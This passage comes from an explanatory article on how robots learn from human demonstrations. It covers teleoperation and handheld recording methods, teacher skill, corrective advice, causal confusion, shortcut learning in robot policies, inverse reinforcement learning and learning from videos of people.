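| Teleoperation with a joystick, virtual-reality controller or second arm | Practice, and usually a robot for every teacher | The robot's own camera images and commands |
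| Handheld gripper with a camera | Doing the task with a gripper instead of fingers | The gripper's path and the view from the wrist |
| Worn device, such as a glove or exoskeleton | Putting up with the equipment | Movements of the hand or body, sometimes with forces |
| Being filmed | Only doing the task | Video without any robot commands |

Moving the arm by hand is usually easiest for beginners. All of Vanc and colleagues' participants found it easiest, and it was the fastest method for every job. Wrapping a cable took an average of 24 seconds by hand, 65 with a joystick and 75 with hand gestures. But the joystick was the most reliable method for picking up a peg from above, where 99 per cent of replays succeeded, compared with 88 per cent for hand guidance. That job needed little wrist rotation, which is awkward to control with a joystick.

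A successful replay doesn't guarantee that a robot can learn from the recording. For *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) had one person record 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks with each of three methods, and trained policies on them. Moving the arm by hand gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but did badly for pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser. The robot had recorded the gripper's positions but not its force, so during replay the pump's resistance stopped the gripper short. The researchers added an extra push, which made the replay work but made the recorded motion jerky.

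In the same study, most of the twelve students preferred moving the arm by hand for a single task but would have chosen teleoperation for collecting a large dataset, because guiding an arm all day is tiring. Mixing the two methods may be a good compromise. For the glass, a mix of 100 demonstrations, some recorded by hand guidance and some in virtual reality, gave a success rate of 75 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for 100 recorded entirely by hand guidance. The difference is one trial in 20, so the mixture saved effort without visibly lowering the success rate.

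People can record demonstrations much faster with handheld grippers than by teleoperation. *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a scissor-shaped gripper that people can either use directly on objects or use to steer a robot. Across four tasks involving pressing and pushing, people recorded 17.8 successful demonstrations in ten minutes when they used the gripper directly and 8.4 when they steered the robot with it. Robots also need resets, safety checks and repairs, so in the pipeline *HiFi-UMI* (2026) describes, each usable teleoperated demonstration took several times as long as a handheld one.

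Part of the advantage comes from touch. Shen and colleagues' gripper passes the force on its fingers to the user's hand, and people recorded 29 per cent more demonstrations with it than with a common trigger-operated device. *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (2026) reports a larger effect for a worn device whose motors let the user feel the force the robot exerts. People flipped boxes 3.3 times as often with this feedback as without it, and 71 per cent as often as with bare hands.

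But faster recording can produce worse data. *ModPack* (2026) compared two methods of collecting demonstrations, with about an hour spent on each. Handheld grippers produced 221 demonstrations and teleoperation produced 102, yet the robot succeeded in only 6 of 20 trials after learning from the handheld set and in 12 of 20 after learning from the teleoperated set. The paper suggests that the handheld recordings may have differed too much from what the robot later saw and did.

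A few demonstrations on the robot may be enough to fix this. In *SuperSuit* (2026), robots trained on data recorded without a robot did much worse than those trained on teleoperated data, but robots trained on 100 such recordings plus 10 from the robot came within one success in 20 of those trained on teleoperated data alone, on each of three tasks. Another solution is to build the robot to match the recording device. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a robot's grippers, cameras and arms together with the recording equipment that people wear. Without any demonstrations on the robot, it completed an average of 82 per cent of the steps in three household tasks, such as putting toys in a basket.

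### Skilled and unskilled teachers

The standard study of teacher quality is Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues' *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), whose data researchers still use under the name robomimic. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each simulated task. Six others, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, recorded 50 each. In the task of putting a square nut on a rod, ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded 78.7 per cent of the time with the single operator's data and 52.7 per cent with the group's, although the group had provided 100 more demonstrations.

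A network with memory of earlier moments narrowed the gap to 6 percentage points, 84.0 against 78.0 per cent. It also changed how useful the weaker teachers were, as the success rates for the same task show.

| Demonstrations used | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the two inexperienced operators | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 from the two experienced operators | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| All 200 together | 46.7 | 73.3 |

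Adding the inexperienced operators' data made the simpler policy worse and the other one better, so whether a mediocre demonstration is worth keeping depends on which algorithm will learn from it. The comparison between one operator and six doesn't isolate the effect of skill, because one person is likely to do the task in much the same way each time.

*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same 300 group demonstrations to test whether leaving some out would help a newer kind of policy. The policy put the nut on the rod 79.7 per cent of the time when trained on all 300, 70.7 per cent with a random half and 76.5 per cent with the shortest half. No selection was significantly better than using everything, though a gain of a few points can't be ruled out. One selection method, meant to favour variety, kept 75 demonstrations, 51 of them from the weakest operators and only two from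 the best. Success fell to 41.7 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for random sets of the same size.

Many scores for demonstration quality mainly measure speed. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) examined a published smoothness score on a task in which the robot moves a drink can. When a skilled operator's demonstration was compared with a weak operator's, the skilled operator's scored higher 95 per cent of the time. Choosing the shorter recording identified the skilled operator 96 per cent of the time, because weak operators took about twice as long. Among recordings of similar length, the smoothness score was right 63 per cent of the time, not far above guessing.

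All the human demonstrations in these comparisons succeeded, so the results don't show that failures are harmless. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that even a few poor demonstrations can do disproportionate damage when engineers use them to adapt a policy already trained on other data. It proposes a score for finding them, but Xu and colleagues showed that this score, too, ranks demonstrations almost exactly by length. It seems safest to choose teachers carefully when collecting a small set for one task, and to be slow to discard successful recordings from a large set.

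### Teaching by correction

People who can't steer a robot well may still see what it should do differently. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar developed a method for them called COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans). While the robot acts, the teacher occasionally presses a key to tell it to do more or less of what it just did, such as using more force or less speed.

The teacher doesn't say how much more, so COACH has to estimate it. The advice h is +1 or −1, and the designer sets a basic step size, e. COACH also keeps a prediction, H, of what the teacher will advise in each situation. In a version that Celemin, Maeda and colleagues describe, each piece of advice has two effects, simplified here to a single situation:

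H becomes H + β(h − H)

the action changes by h × e × (|H| + 0.05)

The learning rate β controls how quickly the prediction follows the advice. Suppose the arm turns its wrist too little before it lowers a cup, with e = 10 degrees, β = 0.3 and H = 0 at the start. The teacher presses "more" on three successive attempts. H rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66, so the wrist turns a further 3.5, 5.6 and 7.1 degrees. If that is slightly too far and the teacher presses "less", H falls to 0.16 and the wrist turns back by only 2.1 degrees. The arm therefore makes larger changes when the teacher repeats the same advice than when the teacher reverses it.

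People also react late, so COACH spreads each correction over the last several moments, giving more weight to the moments the person was more likely responding to. The correction also affects similar situations, so the teacher doesn't have to repeat it for every cup.

Celemin, Maeda and colleagues report that people without expertise trained good policies for robots by correcting them, even though these people could not steer the robots well enough to do the task themselves. *A framework for learning continuous actions from corrective advice* (2018), Celemin's doctoral thesis, adds that the robots outperformed people who were learning to steer them. Many of the tasks involved balancing or robot soccer, in which a person steering the robot must react correctly many times a second. Corrections can come late and only occasionally, because the policy accumulates them.

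Corrections can also refine a demonstration. Five people each drew a set of letters five times, and a simulated arm learned to write from the drawings. The participants then either drew each letter five more times or used four direction keys to correct the arm during five attempts. The new drawings reduced the error by about 40 per cent and the corrections by about 80 per cent. However, the participants could see the ideal letter on the screen as they corrected the arm, and someone teaching a robot in a kitchen would not have such a guide.

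COACH still needs a teacher who knows which direction is better. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticises such methods for treating the corrected action as the best one, when the teacher may only have meant it as an improvement.

### When two good teachers disagree

Suppose a robot has to carry cups past a stool. One teacher always steers 30 centimetres to the left of it and the other 30 centimetres to the right. Both are safe. If the robot learns a single sideways position a by minimising the average squared distance from its teachers, it minimises

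½(a + 30)² + ½(a − 30)² = a² + 900

The error is lowest at a = 0, where the robot hits the stool. It is 900 there, compared with 1,800 if the robot follows either teacher perfectly. More demonstrations of the same kind only reinforce the middle path. If three quarters of the demonstrations go left, the robot aims 15 centimetres to the left, which may still be a collision.

Averaging is sometimes sensible. If one teacher passes at 28 centimetres and the other at 32 on the same side, the robot can pass at 30. The hard part is telling imprecision from a choice between two good methods. Such choices are common even in simple tasks. *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks* (2023) mentions that people can draw the letter "I" upwards or downwards equally well. If a robot averaged those two motions, they would cancel out and it would draw nothing.

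The simplest remedy is to make the teachers agree. A company can tell everyone to pass on the left, though the robot then doesn't learn what to do when something blocks the left. Engineers can also label each demonstration with its teacher or method and choose one label when the robot runs. If the teachers had a reason to differ, such as a child standing on one side, the robot's inputs need to include that reason.

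Another remedy is a policy that can represent several good actions. Tao and colleagues credit diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a motion step by step, with bringing this ability to robots. Such a policy may go left on one run and right on the next, but seldom through the middle. Choosing a stretch of motion at once also helps, because a robot that chose again at every instant might waver in front of the stool. Once the robot is clearly on one side, the demonstrations from there agree. Memory can help for a similar reason, which may be why Mandlekar and colleagues found that it helped more with six operators than with one.

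None of these methods can resolve a disagreement about what people want. If one family member wants a gap left in the rack for the big pan and another wants every slot full, a robot that alternates will annoy both, so someone has to decide how it should load the rack.

### Programs as teachers

The teacher can also be a program. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) explains that a program that already works may still be worth imitating because it is slow, needs a lot of memory or handles only small problems. For example, a planner might take 30 seconds to find a path through a crowded cupboard, while a network trained on thousands of its paths could propose one almost immediately.

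A program can also teach using information that the robot won't have. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation with access to the exact shape of the ground and its friction. They then trained a second policy to reproduce the first policy's actions using only sensors in the robot's body, and the second policy walked on real rough ground.

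A program that teaches the robot can use information that the robot's camera doesn't show. Suppose a cup is hidden behind the left bowl in half the scenes and behind the right bowl in the others, and only the program has access to the cup's position. The camera image is the same in both cases, so the robot sees its teacher reach left half the time and right half the time, with nothing in the image to explain the difference. A person who had to steer using the robot's camera would move a bowl and look, and the robot could learn to do that too.

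A program can teach a robot a task only if it can do the task itself. In 2021, Mandlekar and colleagues had people demonstrate all five of their simulated tasks, but could get machine demonstrations for only two, because reinforcement learning failed at the rest even after a lot of tuning. Language models such as GPT-6 Astra have since widened the range of tasks that programs can demonstrate.

For delicate work, a person may still be a much cheaper teacher than a program. Jia and colleagues' agent needed about $24 in model fees to fold a real towel. At the rate Shen and colleagues measured with their handheld gripper, a worker paid $20 an hour would earn about 19 cents per demonstration. The tasks differ and model prices may fall, but the gap is more than a hundredfold. Someone also has to tell a program how a family wants its dishes stacked before it can demonstrate the task.

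### Demonstrating as a job

Most large collections of demonstrations come from paid workers, not from robots' owners. Figure reported in February 2025 that it had trained its Helix model on about 500 hours of teleoperation. The Chinese company AgiBot used about 100 robots to record more than a million demonstrations for a public dataset released around the same time. By November 2025, the American company Generalist AI had over 270,000 hours of recordings of manual work and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Adding that much would take at least 250 people each recording for 40 hours a week. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to $200,000 a week.

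Companies more readily publish how many hours of data they collect than how many operators they employ or what they pay them. A 2024 Tesla job advertisement, however, offered up to $48 an hour to wear a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset, walk for more than seven hours a day and carry up to 30 pounds. Applicants had to be between 5 feet 7 and 5 feet 11 inches tall, which has nothing to do with how well someone can do the tasks.

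Some operators control robots remotely in other people's homes. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have employees steer the robot, with the owner's permission, through chores it couldn't yet do. The employee is skilled with the robot and the owner knows the household's rules, but the owner has to let a stranger see inside the home.

Other workers record demonstrations without touching a robot. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2025 that employees of a data company in Karur, in southern India, folded towels hundreds of times with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The company sometimes had to delete 150 or 200 videos because of small mistakes in folding or placing. Deleting them makes the job tedious and may also make the data less useful, since a video of a worker dropping a towel and picking it up again can show the robot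 how to recover from a mistake.

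## What the robot should imitate

A recording of someone doing a job contains a lot that isn't part of the job. When a worker folds a towel with a camera on her forehead, the video shows which hand she prefers, how fast she works that morning and what else is on the table. A robot that learns from the video shouldn't reproduce all of this.

*A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration* (Billing and Hellström, 2010) treats a behaviour as the set of all runs the teacher would accept, each recorded as sensor readings and commands. For example, "go to the door" is every run in which the robot ends up by a door in an acceptable way. The robot sees a few of these runs and has to guess the rest, which it can't do without assumptions about what matters.

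### A cup, a vase and a cough

Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup from the left end of a table to a coaster at the right end, where a guest is sitting. The person goes around a vase in the middle and stops for two seconds to cough. The next day, the vase is gone, and the robot's behavior depends on what it copied.

| What the robot copies | What it does without the vase |
|---|---|
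| Motor commands | Sends the same commands at the same moments, so it makes the detour and the pause. If the cup is fuller, the arm sags and may miss the coaster |
| Path of the hand | Makes the same detour, whatever the cup weighs. It pauses only if it also copies the timing |
| Effect on objects | Gets the cup onto the coaster by any route, probably a straight line |
| Plan | Grips the cup, goes past the vase and puts the cup down. With no vase, it either skips the second step or gets stuck |
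| Goal | Puts the cup within the guest's reach. If the guest now sits at the left end, the cup stays there |

A robot that imitates the items in the lower rows can cope with more changes, but it has to guess more. The recording may include the motor commands, whereas the robot has to infer the person's goal, which might have been to serve the guest, protect the table or clear a space for a laptop.

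The right level of imitation also depends on the job. In a dance, the robot has to copy the whole movement. If it is carrying soup, it has to keep the bowl upright all the way, so matching the final position isn't enough. A robot putting a cup in a dish rack can choose its own route across the counter but should probably copy the last few centimetres, where the cup comes down between the prongs.

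More recordings of the same scene would help the robot discard the pause for a cough, because people cough at different moments and the pause may occur in only one recording out of twenty. They would not explain the detour around the vase, which occurs in all twenty. To find out why the person takes the detour, the robot needs to see what they do when the vase is somewhere else.

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot should copy a person's speed as well as their path. Their robot runs Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a vision-language-action model. An operator takes over when something is going wrong, and a small network learns from these takeovers to add a correction to the model's actions. Operators often slow down near the target because steering a robot is fiddly, so the researchers kept the operator's path but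 replaced the operator's speed with the model's. If the model would have moved the arm 2 centimetres in one step and the operator moved it half a centimetre, the network learns to aim for the point 2 centimetres along the operator's path.

In simulation, the robot placed a soft pad on a target successfully 95 per cent of the time with this adjustment and 77.5 per cent when it also copied the pace. The result might differ for a full cup, because people also slow down to avoid spilling.

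With GPT-6 Astra, which is too slow for step-by-step corrections, Guo and colleagues also left out the arm's path. They told the model only where the arm was at the start and end of each operator takeover. After two or three takeovers for the same type of failure, the model often largely stopped failing that way. In simulation, its success at attaching a camera to a tripod rose from 0 to 50 per cent.

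### Arms of different lengths

A robot can't copy every aspect of a movement if its body differs from the teacher's. Researchers call this the correspondence problem. Suppose a person's upper arm is 30 centimetres long and the forearm and hand together add another 30, while the two parts of the robot's arm are each 40. When the person reaches straight out, the hand is 60 centimetres from the shoulder. A robot that copies the joint angles reaches 80 centimetres and may knock the cup over. To put its gripper where the hand was, it must bend its elbow about 83 degrees. Comparing joint angles had also failed for Merel and colleagues' humanoid.

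Hands differ even more than arms. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes robot hands that range from two parallel jaws to several jointed fingers, as well as soft hands that bend around an object. A person can turn a pen by rolling it between the fingers, while a robot with parallel jaws can put the pen down and pick it up at another angle. The robot can therefore copy the effect on the pen even though it can't copy the finger movement.

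The robot's senses also have to correspond to the person's. A person who feels a cup slipping grips it harder. If the robot has no sense of touch, its recording of the demonstration includes the tighter grip but not the reason for it.

*A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) describes the different ways of gathering examples in terms of two mappings. The record mapping goes from what the teacher did and sensed to what is in the recording, and the embodiment mapping goes from the recording to something the robot can do. If the teacher moves the robot's arm by hand, which researchers call kinesthetic teaching, the embodiment mapping is trivial for the arm's positions because the robot's own joints have just passed through them.

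When a person demonstrates a task by moving the robot's arm, the recording can still be flawed. The joints record where the arm went but not how hard the person pushed, which matters when pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser. The person also judges the distance to the cup by eye, perhaps from an angle the robot's camera doesn't have. And the camera may record the person's hands on the arm. If the robot learns to rely on seeing them, it won't have that cue when it works alone, so engineers often replay the motion without the person and record the images then.

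### Braking when the brake light is on

The teacher's hands are a cue that predicts the right action without being the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard can predict the driver's braking very well from the light.

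Suppose the driver starts or stops braking in only 5 of every 100 frames. A policy that brakes whenever the brake light is on matches the driver in the other 95. But when this policy drives the car, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes. Testing the policy on more recordings of the driver wouldn't reveal the fault, because the light nearly always matches the driver's braking in those too.

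De Haan and colleagues measured the effect in five simulated tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. Programs trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations. One learner received the usual information about the state, while another also received the previous action, which in the games was a small number on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. The learners given the previous action did worse; they either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the learner that saw the number was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but scored lower when it played.

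Nobody could have identified the false cue from statistics on the recordings. In the hill task, the cue was the previous action, which carried 0.654 bits of information about the next one. That is between the 0.377 and 0.707 bits carried by the two variables the expert used.

A driving network given the car's recent path can roughly infer the driver's last action. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared networks with and without the path in a realistic driving game. The network with the path predicted the driver better, with an error score of 0.834 compared with 0.989. But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38, although the numbers of collisions varied a lot.

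Their remedy is to test different guesses about which state variables cause the expert's actions. If the state has n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They trained one network to act on any subset of the variables, then ran it with different subsets and used the total reward of each run to work out which variables to keep. A few tens of runs were enough for the hill and the hopper. In another version, they asked the expert what to do in states where the subsets disagreed most, but this didn't work for the games. The version that worked best needs a score for each run, which may be hard to get if someone chose to teach the task by example because its reward was hard to write.

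Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis. They point out that the learner in these experiments could see everything that influenced the expert, so no hidden cause could have confused it. With unlimited recordings of every kind of situation, including many in which a pedestrian steps out while the light is off, a flexible enough network would learn to brake for pedestrians. They blame limited data or an unsuitable network, and argue that feedback makes the problem worse, because once the learner brakes by mistake, it sees that it has just braked and keeps braking.

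The two groups agree that more data would not help if the real cause were hidden. Their disagreement mainly affects the choice of remedy. Engineers can hide a misleading cue from the robot if that is the problem, but Spencer and colleagues note that policies often need their past actions as input to move smoothly. If the problem instead comes from the situations the robot gets itself into, engineers have to correct for those.

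Later methods for hiding cues need less help from the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that learns entirely from recordings, but it hides only the previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which each demonstration starts and use the results to decide which inputs to mask. They prove that under certain assumptions their method never masks an input the expert used, but they tested it only on two simple control problems.

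### Camera angles and bookshelves

Large models trained on many robots have the same weakness. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three such models to put a spoon on a towel in simulation. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of their training data.

The researchers then reproduced the fault on a real arm with π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They trained it to handle one object filmed from one camera position and a second object filmed from another. When they asked for the second object with the camera in the first position, the arm went for the first object. It had learned to choose by the camera angle and ignore the instruction. The success rate in such new combinations was 20 per cent. It rose to 75 per cent after the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from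 both positions, and to 55 per cent when they instead used software to generate views from the other position.

Xing and colleagues also give a formula for the strength of such a shortcut. If two collections of demonstrations have no camera angles or objects in common, the link between angle and object, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of angles and objects within the two collections, in bits. With one angle and one object in each collection, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common angles and four equally common objects in each, C is 8 and the link is a third. Even then, the camera angle still reveals which collection a picture comes from, so variety weakens the shortcut without removing it. The third object helped because it gave the two collections something in common. Variety can even do harm. When Xing and colleagues increased the number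 of camera positions in a simulated test from two to ten but gave each task its own position, success in new combinations fell to zero.

It can be hard to tell which cue a robot is using. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, each motion mostly appeared with one background colour. A method for tracing failures to particular demonstrations identified those showing horizontal pulls against a white background as the cause. After the researchers rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded in 84 per cent of trials. A rival method wrongly attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was the correct cue for choosing a pull.

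Engineers can also change the training instead of the data. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that some vision-language models are much more prone to visual shortcuts than others. It also describes a training method that makes robot policies less likely to use these shortcuts, and that often eliminated them in simulation and on real robots.

Guo and colleagues found another misleading input in their own system. The correction that their small network has to learn is

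correction = operator's action − model's action

If the network is given the model's planned action, it can cancel that action by copying it with a minus sign, which leaves it to learn the operator's whole action from a handful of takeovers. In the pad task, the model alone succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding a network that received the model's action lowered the rate to 40 per cent, while adding one that received only the size of the planned movement raised it to 95 per cent. Guo and colleagues prove that when the network receives the model's action, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the whole action. The experiment is better evidence than the proof, because the model works out its action from the same camera images, and a powerful enough network could do so too without being given the action.

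### Children who copy needless steps

Children also copy things that don't matter. In 2005, Horner and Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it in a lower opening to get the reward. When the box was transparent and the first step was visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped it, but the children still copied it.

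In 2007, Lyons, Young and Keil trained children to point out an adult's silly, unnecessary actions and told them not to copy these actions, but the children largely kept copying them. The researchers argued that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as necessary. Other psychologists think children copy to fit in, or because they take the demonstration as the proper way to do things.

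The children still got their reward because they copied the useful step as well as the useless one, whereas the car that relied on its brake light failed to learn the useful step. Copying too much is therefore often the safer mistake, especially for a learner that understands little. For example, someone who knows nothing about bacteria might think it pointless to wash a chopping board after cutting raw chicken.

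Even infants may not copy everything they see. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When the adult's hands were free, 69 per cent of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, 21 per cent did. The researchers concluded that the infants thought she used her forehead because of the blanket, so they used their hands instead. Paulus and colleagues later offered a simpler explanation. Infants put their hands on the table when they lean forward, as the adult did when her hands were free, so they may have found that movement easier to copy.

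If the infants did reason this way, they solved the problem of the vase. When a demonstrator takes a detour for a visible reason, the learner needn't copy it once that reason is gone. If there is no visible reason, the detour may be part of the task.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to automate this reasoning by inferring the reward behind the teacher's behaviour. The robot can then pursue that reward in its own situation. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They argued that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

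The reward can be shorter than the policy. In a kitchen with a million possible states, a complete policy lists a million actions, while a reward might consist of a few numbers. The reward should also transfer better to new conditions, as Arora and Doshi (2021) explain in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*. If somebody polishes the table, a robot that learned how fast to slide the cup on the old surface will overshoot, but the reward is still correct because the cup still belongs on the coaster. However, the robot then has to work out a new policy by planning or practice, because the reward leaves out how to do the task, which may be the hard part when the cup is wet.

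Most early methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the situation:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

The designer chooses the features φ, and the robot infers the weights w. Arora and Doshi mention a well-known success in which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

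For the cup, suppose there are two features, the seconds spent carrying it and the seconds spent close to the vase. Going around takes 4 seconds, none of them close to the vase. Going straight takes 2 seconds, one of them close to the vase. If each second of carrying has a penalty of a and each second close to the vase adds a penalty of b, the total penalty is 4a for the detour and 2a + b for the straight route. The person took the detour, so b is at least 2a. This gives a lower limit on how much the person cares about the vase compared with time, but not an exact figure.

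Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a robot can do as well as the teacher without knowing the exact reward weights. If its average feature totals match the teacher's, its total reward is the same whatever the weights are. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) extend this to approximate matches. If the differences in the totals add up to at most ε and no weight is larger than 1 in magnitude, the rewards differ by at most ε. A robot that takes 0.3 seconds longer than the person and spends 0.1 seconds more near the vase therefore loses at most 0.4 in reward.

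Their algorithm reaches a match in three repeated steps:

1. Find the weights under which the teacher outperforms all the robot's policies so far by the widest margin.
2. Find the best policy for those weights, by planning or reinforcement learning.
3. Add this policy to the list, and stop once no weights give the teacher a significant advantage.

The guarantee covers only the listed features. If the cup is full and nobody listed spilling, the robot can match both totals and still spill the drink. The guarantee also applies only to the scene where the teacher worked. If the vase were removed, a robot that still aimed for the teacher's total of 4 seconds would waste 2 of them. It needs the reward weights to know that it should now go straight, and Abbeel and Ng say that their method may never recover the teacher's reward. Rewards were attractive because they transfer to new scenes, and feature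 matching loses that advantage.

### Allowing for an inconsistent teacher

People don't always choose the best route, and many different mixtures of routes can have the same average totals. The maximum-entropy method deals with both problems by choosing the most random behaviour that matches the teacher's totals. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory τ is then

p(τ) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z

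Here φ(τ) lists the feature totals of the trajectory, w · φ(τ) is its total reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. To find the weights, the robot compares the teacher's total for each feature with the total its current weights predict. It raises the weight if the teacher's total is larger, lowers it if the teacher's is smaller, and repeats this until the totals match. Researchers have used this method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records to learn how taxi drivers in Pittsburgh choose their routes.

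Suppose the person goes around the vase nine times in ten and straight past it once, and there are no other routes. The detour is then nine times as likely, so its reward must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. In terms of the two costs:

(2a + b) − 4a = b − 2a = 2.2

The demonstrations now give an exact figure for only one combination of a and b. If a is 0, b is 2.2, and the person doesn't care about time. If a is 1, b is 4.2. Both pairs of values predict the same behaviour while the vase is there, but without it, a person with the first pair would have no preference between the detour and the straight line.

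### Why a reward of zero fits everything

Ng and Russell noticed an even more basic ambiguity. Suppose the reward is zero in every state. Every policy π then has the total

J(π) = E [ Σ γᵗ × 0 ] = 0

If the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, including the teacher's. A reward of zero therefore explains any demonstration perfectly, including one in which a person throws the cup at the vase. This is true even if the robot knows what the teacher would do in every possible state.

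Many rewards can still explain the teacher's behavior after the zero reward is excluded. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the general condition for rewards that depend only on the state. In every state, the average future reward after the teacher's action must be at least as high as after any other action. These conditions are linear in the reward, so doubling a reward that satisfies them, or adding two such rewards, gives another that does. Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping rewards enlarge the set further, since adding one never changes which policy is best.

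The maximum-entropy formula rules out a reward of zero, because that would make the person choose each route half the time. But the formula relies on an assumption about how rewards and mistakes are linked, which may be false. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without any such assumption, behaviour is compatible with every possible reward. For example, someone who hates going around vases but always does the opposite of what they want would behave exactly like a sensible person who likes going around them. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to resolve this ambiguity.

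The true reward transfers well, but the reward a robot infers may be wrong in a way that shows only when the scene changes. If the person took a detour along the back edge of the table, for instance, the robot might have learned that the person likes that edge.

### Evidence that narrows the choice

Watching the same person in a different scene helps most directly. Suppose that with the vase gone, the person goes straight nine times in ten. The detour takes 2 seconds longer, so 2a must be 2.2, and the two scenes together give a = 1.1 and b = 4.4. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that if a person's choices follow a model like the maximum-entropy one, perfect knowledge of their behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

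A teacher can also supply examples that nobody would demonstrate as good behaviour. If the teacher ranks a run that passes close to the vase below a slow one, that rules out reward functions that score the close run higher, and nobody has to change the table. Brown and colleagues use comparisons this way. The teacher can also correct the robot as it moves. If someone pushes the arm away from the vase but lets it take any route elsewhere, the robot learns where the route matters.

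A sentence is often the easiest evidence for a person to provide. If the person says "Mind the vase", the robot can infer that they want to avoid the vase rather than that they like the back edge of the table. The robot can't infer how many seconds of delay avoiding the vase is worth, but it may not need that number if it keeps well away. Language could also help with the cough, because a language model that recognises it in the video can ignore the two-second pause, whereas a method that assumes the teacher acts perfectly would have to treat the pause as something the person wanted.

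### Robots that learn from videos of people

A video of a person contains no robot commands, so the robot has to imitate something more abstract, such as the path of the hand or its effect on objects. Lepert, Fang and Bohg's *Phantom* (2025) copies the path of the hand. It edits videos of people until they resemble recordings of a robot:

1. A network estimates the position of the person's hand in each frame, with the help of a depth camera.
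2. The thumb and index finger determine where a two-fingered gripper would be, how it would be turned and how far it would be open.
3. Software removes the person's arm from the picture and draws a robot arm in its place.
4. A policy learns to predict the gripper's movements from the edited pictures.

With no robot data in training, a real robot arm succeeded up to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The tasks included sweeping, inserting an object and handling deformable objects. The method reduces the correspondence problem to matching two fingers with two jaws, so it would have trouble imitating a person who rolled a pen between four fingers.

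*EgoZero* (2025) uses recordings from smart glasses and represents the scene as a set of points, which look much the same whether a hand or a gripper is moving the object. Trained on about 20 minutes of recordings per task, again without robot data, a real arm succeeded 70 per cent of the time across seven tasks. In September 2025, Figure reported that its humanoid had learned, using only videos of people, to walk through cluttered rooms to a place named in an instruction. Learning to walk this way avoids the problem of matching hands, because the robot only has to copy where the person went.

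In December 2025, Physical Intelligence tested whether a model that could already control robots could learn something new from videos of people. In one task, the robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons, but only the human videos showed someone sorting them by colour, so the model had to learn the sorting rule from people. Adding such videos roughly doubled performance on tasks that appeared only in the human data. The videos helped only after the model had trained on a large variety of robot data.

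In 2026, coding agents began to use videos in a similar way. Jia and colleagues' towel-folding agent could take the order of the folds from a video of a person, but it worked out the robot arm's movements itself. It didn't need fingers like the person's, which avoided most of the correspondence problem.

Video also doesn't show how hard the person pressed. A robot learning to use a soap pump could practise until soap comes out or, if it has a force sensor, press until the pump stops.

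## How a policy is learned from teaching

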